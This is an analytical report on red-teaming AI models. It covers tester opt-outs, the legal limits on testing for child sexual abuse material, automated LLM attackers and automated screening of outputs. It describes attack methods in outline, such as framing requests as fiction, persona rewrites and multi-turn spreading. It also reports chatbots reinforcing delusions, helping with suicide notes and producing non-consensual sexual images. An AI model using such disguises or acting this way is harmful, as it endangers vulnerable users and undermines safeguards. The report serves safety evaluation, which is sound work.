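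The same interviews show that assigning topics can narrow what testers look for. One tester at a social media company worked from a fixed list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Such lists ensure that someone tests the named topics, but they leave testers little time or encouragement to look for unlisted harms.

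Psychological screening takes the choice away from applicants. How many testers it excludes depends heavily on the criteria organisers set. The Korean rule excluded seven of 117 applicants, or 6%. A developer that rejected everyone with a history of anxiety would lose far more. In the DeepMind exercise, 33% of participants reported anxiety and 16% reported depression, with some reporting both. There is no evidence that they were worse testers, and some may have known more than their colleagues about harms such as self-harm advice.

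It is also unclear how well screening protects people. A quarter of the participants in the Korean study had worrying reactions despite passing the screen. The seven excluded applicants never did the task, so there is no way to know whether they would have reacted worse or coped well. Screening also requires an employer to collect sensitive health information. Gillespie and colleagues point out that monitoring testers' well-being can turn into workplace surveillance, and that bad results increase the employer's legal risk, which gives it a reason not to monitor too closely.

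### Sending volunteers to the gaps

Organisers can let testers refuse topics and still cover the unpopular ones if they find out early which topics people refuse. Before the exercise, they could list the harm categories, let each tester privately mark those they won't work on without giving a reason, and count how many testers remain for each. If there are too few, they could ask for volunteers or recruit from outside. Ganguli and colleagues make a similar recommendation, suggesting that organisers combine free exploration with assignments from a list of known harms.

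Small teams are the most likely to need outside help. If each tester has a 90% chance of declining a particular topic, there is a 35% chance that nobody in a team of ten is willing to test it, compared with 4% in a team of 30. This assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues with similar backgrounds will often decline the same topics, so the real risk is probably higher. Of the 13 people who told Ren and colleagues their team's size, ten reported ten members or fewer.

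Volunteers can greatly improve coverage of a neglected topic while raising overall coverage much less. Suppose a model has 100 severe failures spread evenly over ten topics, and testers attempt 90% of the failures in eight topics but only 20% in the two they dislike. They attempt 76 of the 100 overall, which doesn't look alarming. If the other four probabilities match the earlier worked example without exposure limits, coverage is 43% overall but just 11% in the two disliked topics. Volunteers who raise the attempts in those topics to 80% would increase coverage there to 45% and overall coverage to 50%.

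Volunteers may have less skill or knowledge than the people they replace. If their chance of eliciting a failure were 0.50 instead of 0.70, coverage in the two topics would reach only 32%, still almost three times the original figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have tested the arrangement in a real exercise.

Volunteers should also have a real choice. Organisers should pay people the same whether they accept or decline, and let them change their minds partway through, as Kim and colleagues did. They should also check who keeps volunteering. If it is always the interns, or always the women, the team has probably recreated the pattern that Ren and colleagues describe. Several volunteers per topic are better than one, because a single volunteer could end up with all of the worst material. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving each tester a mix of projects, an idea they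 take from research on burnout among social workers.

Some topics will attract no volunteers. A team can then try automated attackers, or state in its report that it did not test the topic. Developers may be reluctant to publish that a topic went untested, but the people deciding whether to release a model need to know whether testers found nothing or did not test the topic.

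## Material that the law forbids testers to create or view

Automated attackers can test topics that nobody volunteers to test, but a legal ban still applies to them. A developer whose software generates child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have broken the law even if nobody looks at the result. The law therefore prevents almost all exposure to this material and almost all direct testing for it, which puts the attempt probability in the five-stage model close to zero.

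### Why good intent may not protect a tester

Criminal law generally distinguishes intent from motive. A tester who asks an image model for CSAM to check its safeguards has a good motive but still intends to obtain illegal images. Unless the law provides a defence for testing, the tester has to hope that prosecutors choose not to bring a case.

According to Ofcom, it is a crime in the UK to make, possess, show or distribute child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or to attempt to. A tester might therefore commit an offence even if the model refuses the request. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the ban covers "pseudo-photographs" (images that look like photographs, including those made with AI). Possessing written advice on how to abuse children is also an offence, so a developer could break the law by keeping a chatbot's answer that contains it.

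Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, confirmed to the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The problem extends beyond CSAM. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes companies as "legally blocked" or at significant legal risk if they test for extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images.

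American testers are in a similar position. Jasmine Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal and that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test for it. The federal government has authorised only one group, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), to handle CSAM. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but this does not prevent federal prosecution.

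Nobody seems to have prosecuted an AI developer over such a test, but legal uncertainty alone can deter people from testing. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child protection technology, has more expertise in this area than most developers. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it could, but holds back because it is unclear which parts are legally risky.

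### The law in late 2026

The UK has created a way to authorise testers, but it does not appear to be in use yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology to investigate whether someone made or adapted it to produce prohibited material, or to find out whether it could produce such material. The defence can cover many offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

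Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. Testers who break the conditions could face a criminal fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a further vote. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM and has it removed.

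The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under it. Until they do, testers have no new defence. The scheme also doesn't require anyone to test. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a news summary, quotes a call to make developers' use of the scheme mandatory.

The same Act creates an offence of making or possessing AI models adapted to produce CSAM, although this offence was not yet in force in summer 2026. There are defences for the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and people acting to prevent or investigate crime. A developer might try to use the last defence, but would have to prove in court that it applied.

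The United States has no equivalent scheme, and Congress does not appear to have passed any safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet set conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Mithani that a narrow federal law would help most. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work on a large scale.

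OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) calls on states to create safe harbours for good-faith research and red-teaming, and on federal policymakers to protect testing with images in cooperation with the Justice Department. It also asks states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a crime even when the safeguards block it. A state that did this without creating a safe harbour could put testers at greater risk.

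Pfefferkorn says some people in Congress oppose a safe harbour because they see it as a favour to large technology companies. But Congress has considered narrow immunity for others who handle CSAM. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police (BillTrack50, *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, 2025). The bill does not cover AI testing.

### What developers do instead

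Developers rarely discuss their methods in public, perhaps because they fear legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Published guidance describes these methods in general terms.

In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on online child protection, recommends testing with lawful content, behaviour and scenarios. Child safety specialists and lawyers help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a lawful substitute. The group acknowledges that these constraints limit what testing can reveal.

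Developers can also remove harmful material from a model's training data. Many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included photographs of real abuse, so removing those photographs may make a model less capable of producing such images. Yet US Senator Cornyn said, when announcing a bill on screening training data, that many companies do not check theirs for harmful material.

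Hash matching is one way to find known images without anyone having to look at them. Software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that the authorities have already identified. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new British rules extend the practice to more websites, including pornography services. The method works well for cleaning data or catching known images that users upload, but a newly generated image usually has no match on the list.

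Prompt-level checks screen the user's request and block it if it seems to ask for CSAM, before the model produces an image. OpenAI also recommends looking at behaviour over time, since some users repeatedly reword a blocked request. A developer can test the check without connecting it to an image model, which avoids creating illegal images. But the check can miss a request that looks innocent and still leads to an illegal result.

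Even careful tests can produce illegal material by accident. Tech Coalition advises companies to decide in advance how staff should respond and where to report it. In the United States, reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Tech Coalition has created a standard form for AI-generated CSAM that shows when the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so investigators can prioritise more urgent cases. Clear instructions probably also improve test coverage, since a frightened tester might otherwise delete the output and tell nobody.

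Engineers usually fix a failure by studying the output, changing the model and running the same prompt again. The law may bar them from doing any of this when the output is CSAM, so a reported failure can still be hard to fix. A similar problem slows Thorn's work on its own models. When one performs badly, Thorn's engineers must wait for feedback from partners who have permission to store and review the material.

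### What indirect tests can and cannot show

Thorn has proposed a way to assess image models without creating CSAM. If a model can produce both pornography and pictures of children, Thorn assumes that it could combine the two. Having both abilities is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show how easily the model would combine them or whether its safeguards would prevent it. Most general-purpose image models can draw children, so the result depends largely on whether they can produce sexual images of adults.

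Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that doesn't produce pornography may be refusing to, and may still have the ability. Even if an open model lacks the ability, people who download it may be able to add it through further training. The UK government reports that offenders already adapt ordinary AI models in this way.

Cleaning the training data does not settle the question either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments on harmless combinations. Redmiles and colleagues automatically removed about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a combination such as a child wearing glasses. If the original data had contained a million images of children, about 60,000 would have remained. The experiments show that incomplete removal can fail, but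 they do not show what would happen if a developer removed every example.

A developer can learn more about the safeguards from lawful substitute requests. If a disguised request for legal output that the developer prohibits gets through, the same disguise might work for CSAM. The tester may then have found a repeatable way to cause a severe failure without causing one. But the developer may have a separate CSAM filter that the substitute never triggers. The test could then make the model look more dangerous than it is, or miss a hole in that filter.

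Refusals are also hard to interpret. If a model refuses all 300 substitute requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. (This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), and it assumes that the requests are independent and typical of what offenders would try.) At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 failures. A refusal also doesn't show what the model would have produced if it had complied. For many other harms, a developer can find out by turning off the safeguards, but the law forbids doing this for CSAM.

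### Has the ban left failures undiscovered?

Thorn's experience shows that the law prevents some tests, but it is much harder to establish that any particular failure reached the public as a result. The UK government argues that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked, but it gives no example.

The best-known incident involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 it produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and some countries banned it, according to a media summary on Riana Pfefferkorn's Stanford HAI profile page. Pfefferkorn argued in the *New York Times* that developers should test their models rigorously for illegal sexual content, but that the law deters them. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage.

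This argument is about incentives and does not establish what went wrong at xAI. There is no public evidence that the company wanted to run a test but decided against it for legal reasons. It could probably have found much of the problem lawfully by testing with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. The ban more plausibly explains failures that affect only images of children.

Hotline figures show that the harm is serious, but not what caused it. The UK government published these IWF figures for the first ten months of each year:

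| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated CSAM that the IWF acted on | 199 | 426 |
| AI-generated images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 |

Each report refers to a web page, which may hold many images, so reports could double while the number of images fell. The number of videos grew much faster. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the government's factsheet implies that it found 13 in 2024. IWF (2026) later reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

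Any link between these figures and a lack of testing is an inference, because the figures do not show which models produced the material or whether earlier testing would have exposed the weakness. Some of the material came from models that offenders had adapted, and testing the original models might not have prevented that. The totals also depend on how hard the IWF looked and what people reported to it.

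### The ban and supervised exceptions

The first reason for the ban is to protect children. The UK government says that AI-generated CSAM often shows real children, including existing victims, and that offenders use it for grooming and blackmail. More realistic fakes could also make it harder for the police to identify children who need help. Test images could add to these harms if they leaked, and a broad exception for testing might attract offenders who pretend to be safety researchers. The ban also protects testers from some of the most distressing material they could encounter.

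The case for exceptions is that offenders can test a model as much as they like, while the people trying to protect children cannot. Pfefferkorn describes red teams as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". A few supervised tests before release might prevent many more images from being made afterwards. Software could do much of the judging, so authorised testing need not expose many people to the material.

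Requiring testers to get a licence in advance seems safer than offering a general defence of good faith. Under the British scheme, ministers can decide who may test and under what conditions before anyone creates an image. With a general defence, a court might have to decide afterwards whether someone was a researcher or an offender. Pfefferkorn suggests reducing this risk in the United States by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers.

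Ministers have yet to settle details that the British scheme depends on. The government has promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and ways to support testers' well-being. High fees or strict conditions could exclude all but the largest companies, although a charity such as the IWF might test models for smaller developers.

Authorised testers could also run indirect and direct tests on the same models and count how often a model passed the indirect test but failed the direct one, which the ban has prevented other testers from measuring. They could publish that number without releasing any images or prompts, and it would give other developers their first real estimate of how far to trust an indirect test.

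## Automated attackers in place of human testers

A language model can do most of a tester's work by writing the prompts, reading the replies and deciding what to try next, so no person has to invent a harmful request or hold the conversation. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) say in *PersonaTeaming* that these automated attackers have drawn interest because human red-teaming is hard to scale up and can expose testers to too much harmful content.

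The idea dates from 2022, when Perez and colleagues showed that a language model could write its own test cases to uncover harmful outputs, according to *RainbowPlus* (2025).

In the five-stage model, an automated attacker changes the first two probabilities, attempt and elicitation. It can raise the elicitation probability by trying thousands of times. Its effect on the attempt probability is harder to predict, because software can't be upset by a subject but usually tests only the harms that somebody has listed.

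### How an automated attack works

A person writes instructions that describe the harm and the automated attacker's task. The attacker writes a prompt and sends it to the target, the AI model under test. A grader scores the reply. The attacker uses the reply and the score to revise the prompt, and tries again until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. The software logs every prompt, reply and score, and reviewers can read all of the successes, a sample of them or just a summary.

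Revising prompts can make an automated attacker much more effective. In the simulations for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, the attacker's first drafts did not work on the targets. After the attacker revised each prompt in response to the targets' replies, roughly 17% of the attacks succeeded.

Other systems start from existing "seed" prompts and vary them. Deng and colleagues added personas to this method by having the attacker rewrite each seed the way an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, might write it. Across six target models, the personas could raise the attack success rate without making the prompts less varied, although the gain depended on the persona.

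### The harm list and the instructions

The list limits what the search can find, so *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describes coverage as "largely a design decision". But when Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, they found that 53 reused an existing classification of harms and only four proposed a new one.

The wording of the instructions also affects the results. In simulations against GLM-5.2, a target with strong safeguards, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm only in general terms, compared with about 5% when they named loss of life or a specific request about making a poison. A team that wanted a high success rate might therefore prefer vague instructions. But the grader counted mild and severe successes alike, so the additional successes may all have been mild.

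Instructions that included examples of harmful behaviour had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These comparisons are weaker evidence because the five sets of instructions, which the researchers adapted from real exercises, also differed in other ways.

### When the attacker refuses

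Most language models have safety training, so a model used as an attacker may refuse to write a disturbing prompt. The same researchers had to switch off their attacker's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, because that mode led to refusals.

An AI attacker's refusals have much the same effect as a human tester's opt-outs. They probably cluster in the most disturbing topics, and a team that overlooks them could conclude that the target resisted the attack. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI models in hacking tests, recommends that logs distinguish refusals from failed attempts and service outages, which its own first draft had confused.

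The company that provides the attacking model can also stop the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes one researcher's account of how OpenAI cut off a laboratory's access to its models because the red-teaming broke its terms of use. A developer that attacks with its own model can avoid this problem, but outside researchers often can't.

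### What happens when only success counts

Some teams train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. If the only reward is for success, the training does little to make the attacker look for a second weakness after it finds one it can exploit.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker this way in three separate runs. The target was also trained to resist the successful attacks, and the two took turns for 12 rounds. Tava tested the attacker against the original target on 26 harmful requests. The attacker's first attempt succeeded for 0% to 4% of the requests before training and for 58% to 85% afterwards, depending on the run.

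Over the same period, the attacks on each request became 37% to 39% less varied. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks, using software that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike, but variety still fell by 28% to 32% among attacks of similar length.

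The attacker also came to favour one kind of disguise. Requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions made up none of the attacker's 20 successes before training, but 63% of its 5,616 successes in the last three training batches of each run. By the end, this disguise accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where three other kinds remained common. Software labelled the disguises, and nobody checked the labels by hand. No comparison run used a different reward, so the experiment can't establish that the reward caused the narrowing.

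An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that received a larger reward when a new attack differed from a reference set. It became slightly less successful on the kinds of harm it was trained on but more successful on new kinds, and its successful attacks were more varied. With some settings, the extra reward made training collapse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a first step in which a language model generates a varied list of goals for the attacker.

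### Many successes but few failures

The Gini–Simpson index is a simple measure of diversity. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing AI agents, defines it as the probability that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of successful attacks in each category, the index is

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A value of 0 means every success is of the same kind, and values near 1 mean the successes are spread over many kinds. The table shows three invented attackers that each send 1,000 prompts to the same AI model. Each category is a distinct severe failure.

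| Attacker | Successful prompts | Success rate | How the successes are spread | Distinct failures | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80% | 784 on one failure, 8 on each of two others | 3 | 0.04 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 5 on each of 20 failures | 20 | 0.95 |
| C | 800 | 80% | 781 on one failure, 1 on each of 19 others | 20 | 0.05 |

Attacker A succeeds eight times as often as B but finds only three distinct failures. If the model has 40 severe failures in all, A has elicited about 8% of them and B has elicited half. Attacker C finds as many failures as B but scores almost as badly as A on the index, because most of its successes are repeats. Teams should therefore report the number of distinct failures as well as the index.

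Counting distinct failures takes judgement because two prompts may share hardly any words and still exploit the same weakness. A measure based on wording can therefore overstate variety. Many researchers don't measure variety. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

### Do people find different failures?

The largest recent comparison of automated and manual attacks is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, an online platform where people try to break protected AI systems. Crucible's 30 language-model challenges involve tasks such as extracting secret information. Users who automated at least some of their work solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.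 The rate was 76.9% for fully automated work and 63.1% for a mixture. However, on some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who used automation.

The comparison between people and software was not fair because users chose their own methods, and those who could automate an attack may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers' first sorting rule also labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up after a few tries probably lowered the manual success rate. Mixed methods may have done worse than full automation because people turned to software when they were stuck on a hard challenge. Extracting a password isn't distressing, so the results don't show what happens when people would rather avoid the subject.

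In an earlier experiment with harmful requests, human testers beat three of the defences tested more often than a combination of automated attacks did. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes a review of the experiment that gives success rates of 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% for the humans and 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% for the automated attacks. Automated attackers have improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed or reversed.

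*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is hard to compare human and automated attackers. Human attackers range from beginners to experts, so their average success rate can understate what the best of them can do. Software can also make many more attempts than people can, so it may find more failures in the same time even if its success rate per attempt is low.

People and software also seem to find different kinds of failure. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that software finds when it has access to the target model's internals. But people discovered some strategies that automated systems had not produced on their own, such as spreading a request over several turns. A team can then add these strategies to the automated attacker's instructions.

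None of these comparisons gives the number of failures that both methods found, which matters most for replacing testers. Suppose people find 30 severe failures and software finds 60. A team that stopped using human testers would lose five failures if the two methods had 25 in common, but 25 if they had only five in common. A developer could measure the overlap by running both methods on the same model with the same list of harms, but nobody seems to have published such a figure for disturbing material.

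A team can also combine human testers with automated attackers. Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to write their own personas and attack a model with help from an automated system. The system's suggestions led them to try approaches they would not have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. Participants who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to escalate the harmful content. Software could take over when testers become reluctant, or testers could write in the third person. Both options might spare testers some discomfort and keep the attack going, but the group was too small to establish either benefit.

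### Transluce's simulated mental health crises

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an unusually large automated evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The evaluation covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Software played 157 users, many designed as difficult cases, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours.

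People could hardly have done this by hand. At five minutes per conversation, reading the transcripts once would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Testers would also have had to play people in crisis. With simulated users, no tester had to do this, and Transluce could test every model with the same users without exposing anyone in a real crisis to a bad reply.

The newest models did much better than older ones and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models helped too readily with farewell notes and creative writing about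 suicide, even when the user's distress was apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the harmful material.

People still did important parts of the work. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health with their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. Fried and Mills report that the companies scanned a week of chats and sent patterns rather than the conversations. People also labelled some of the material to check the simulated users and the judges.

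Seven of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven during the evaluation, including the willingness to help with creative writing about a user's own suicide. If the team had fixed the list of behaviours in advance, the scores might have omitted some of the most important remaining failures.

Rare failures can go undetected even in 50,000 conversations. Divided evenly, that is about 650 per model variant, so a failure that occurs in 0.01% of a variant's conversations would have only a 6% chance of appearing even once.

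### What reused prompts leave out

Many automated tests begin with a public set of harmful prompts. This spares people from writing new ones and makes results easier to compare, but it also passes on the choices and mistakes of whoever wrote the originals. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who work with such sets, of whom 12 had created their own and 10 had reused existing ones.

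Researchers who reused a prompt set generally adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. They also inherited its repetitive prompts. According to one paper, BeaverTails, a widely used set, lists more than 100 harmful actions, but most of its sentences reword the same one. Another paper found that many prompts in AdvBench differed only superficially. A team could run hundreds of such prompts and test far fewer distinct harms.

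Automation may not add the missing variety. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that several automated methods produced prompts whose meaning overlapped heavily with that of their seed prompts. Combining public test sets can add more variety. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) maps three major test sets onto a grid of 24 combinations of target and attack technique. Together the sets covered at most six of these combinations, and no combination appeared in more than one set. Coverage looks higher, at about 80%, when counting individual kinds of attack, because the tests concentrate on the areas researchers have studied most.

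Reuse can also remove the circumstances that make an output harmful. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners examined single prompts and replies, which can't reveal a failure that develops over a long conversation. They tended to assess risk for users in general, without considering how a child or an older person might react. Harm can also depend on the language of the prompt. When one practitioner asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would damage their eyesight, the English reply was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to keep using the phone.

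The interviewees may not be typical of commercial red teams. Fifteen were doctoral students, and only three of the invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. Large developers may have better private prompt sets and more access to specialists.

None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend that such experts, and the groups a model might harm, help decide what to test. People with direct experience of a harm could then help plan the attacks without having to carry them out or read every result.

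## Automated screening of what people are shown

Automated attackers can produce far more outputs than people can read, so a grader often decides which ones a person sees. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a named classifier to judge outputs and 35 used a language model, while only 13 used human annotators. (Some used more than one.)

Screening protects reviewers by keeping most outputs, and sometimes the worst ones, off their screens. In the five-stage model it mainly affects delivery. It also changes how often reviewers see severe failures, which affects how well they recognise them.

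### From score to screen

The grader gives each output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the team sets thresholds for how to handle it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.98. If an output scores 0.3, the software records it as safe and nobody looks at it. An output that scores 0.8 goes into a review queue, and the reviewer may see it blurred or in greyscale. An output that scores 0.99 is labelled automatically and stays hidden. The team can also have a language model summarise an output and show reviewers the summary.

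Teams can combine these steps, but each design has its own blind spot:

| Design | What people see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-only queue | Outputs that score above a threshold | Severe failures with low scores |
| Automatic labelling of clear violations | Outputs with uncertain scores | Wrong severity labels, and details of the worst failures |
| Machine-written descriptions | A summary in place of the output | Whatever the summary omits or gets wrong |

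### What a flag-only queue leaves out

Suppose a red team has 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are severe failures. The grader flags 95% of the severe failures (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 5% of the other outputs (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 190 severe failures and 4,990 other outputs. People see these 5,180 items, about a twentieth of the total, and nobody sees the remaining 94,820, which include 10 severe failures.

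The obvious safeguard, a random check of 1,000 unflagged items, would miss all 10 severe failures about 90% of the time. People would have to read about 24,500 unflagged items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 1,000 is also weak reassurance, because at 95% confidence it can't rule out 280 severe failures among the unflagged items, which is more than the whole set contains.

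Lowering the threshold catches more of the severe failures but gives people more outputs to read. The next table assumes that the scores of severe failures and of other outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% and 5% figures above.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Items people see | Severe failures never shown | Severe share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
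| 1% | 83% | 1,160 | 34 | 14% |
| 5% | 95% | 5,180 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 98% | 10,180 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 20,160 | 1 | 1.0% |

Reviewers can find missed severe failures with less work by checking the items just below the threshold. Under the same assumptions, the 1,000 unflagged items with the highest scores would contain 1.7 severe failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a random 1,000. The chance of finding at least one among those highest-scoring items would be about 85%.

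Having people check borderline outputs catches a grader's misses only if those misses score near the threshold. OpenAI Moderation, one of the classifiers that Wan and colleagues tested, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful outputs it missed were replies to misinformation requests. Failures like these may score close to zero. Some graders also give few middling scores. When a language model rated outputs from 0 to 10, its scores clustered at the two ends, so the attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whichever cutoff Wan and colleagues used. A team with a grader like that has few borderline outputs to check and would do better to sample at random within the harm types that the grader doesn't cover.

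A team can also set the threshold low enough to catch every harmful item it already knows about. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes this as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data, but the guarantee doesn't cover new items. With 100 known harmful items, up to about 3% of similar new ones could still fall below the threshold, and that limit doesn't apply to new harmful items of a different kind.

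### Letting software label the clearest violations

A flag-only queue reduces the reading but still sends people nearly all of the worst material. Automatic labelling spares them much of it.

In *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022) used a version of this to build a training set of disturbing images. A person labelled 1,000 disturbing images and 1,000 harmless ones. Software then compared each remaining image with these and, if it found very close matches, copied the label that most of them had. It labelled 92.54% of the data this way, so a person had to look at about one image in 13.

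An image with no close match got no label. This matters little when collecting training data, since not every image is needed. But a red team needs the unfamiliar outputs because they may be failures that nobody has seen before, so a person would have to judge all of them.

Even a clear violation can need human review, because a label such as "sexual content" doesn't record everything a moderator looks for. A grader may correctly classify an image as pornographic, but the severity may depend on how old the person in it appears to be. Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Image Safeguarding* that moderators also look for tattoos, scars and landmarks that could identify a victim or a place.

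Automatic labels are easier to check than unflagged items. If a tenth of the labels give the wrong severity class, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. But to check that sample, someone has to look at 30 of the worst outputs.

### Reading a description of the output

A reviewer can learn what an image contains by reading a description instead of looking at it. Bethany and colleagues built a system in which classifiers for sexually explicit, cyberbullying and self-harm images guide a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. It described one image as a woman making an offensive gesture with her middle finger. The system sorted images into the three categories with 93.9% accuracy, but a description can be incomplete even when the category is correct.

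Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, give examples of how a vision-language model can fail at screening images. Asked to describe an image that broke a rule against pornography, the model described a person in a pink headscarf attending to someone outdoors and left out the sexual content. It gave a vague and inaccurate account of what a second image implied, and refused to say whether a third broke the rule.

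The refusal is the least dangerous of these errors, because the reviewer knows that something is missing. The headscarf description makes the picture sound harmless, so a reviewer would have no reason to open the original. Letting reviewers open any image they are unsure about is otherwise a good safeguard, but it wouldn't help here.

Bao and colleagues reduced these errors by sharpening each image, zooming in on parts of it and having the model describe it several times. A language model then checked the descriptions, and any text in the image, against the rules. This raised accuracy by up to 54.3% over existing tools. The tests used content-moderation image datasets, not red-team outputs, and vision-language models have since improved. Nobody seems to have measured how often a description of a red-team output leaves out the detail that makes it severe.

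Descriptions of text have a similar weakness. "The reply gives instructions for making a poison" identifies the type of harm but not whether the instructions are complete enough to work. A reviewer who needs to know that has to read the reply, which is unlikely to be very distressing in this case. Descriptions are most useful for graphic images and video, where seeing the original does the most harm, but a model can also most easily overlook something in these formats.

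### How often graders miss harmful outputs

Real graders can do much better or much worse than the 95% sensitivity in the example. Three recent studies published enough detail to calculate a grader's sensitivity. Wan and colleagues compared OpenAI Moderation with human labels. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how language and time frame affect the safety of AI models, two experts checked a grader's verdicts on 270 replies. *SARSteer* (2025) describes a similar check on 500 replies from AI models that accept audio.

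| Study | Harmful outputs missed | Sensitivity | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (OpenAI Moderation) | 35 of 48 | 27% | 45 of 992 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 194 | about 87% | 10 of about 76 |
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 | 98% | 43 of 314 |

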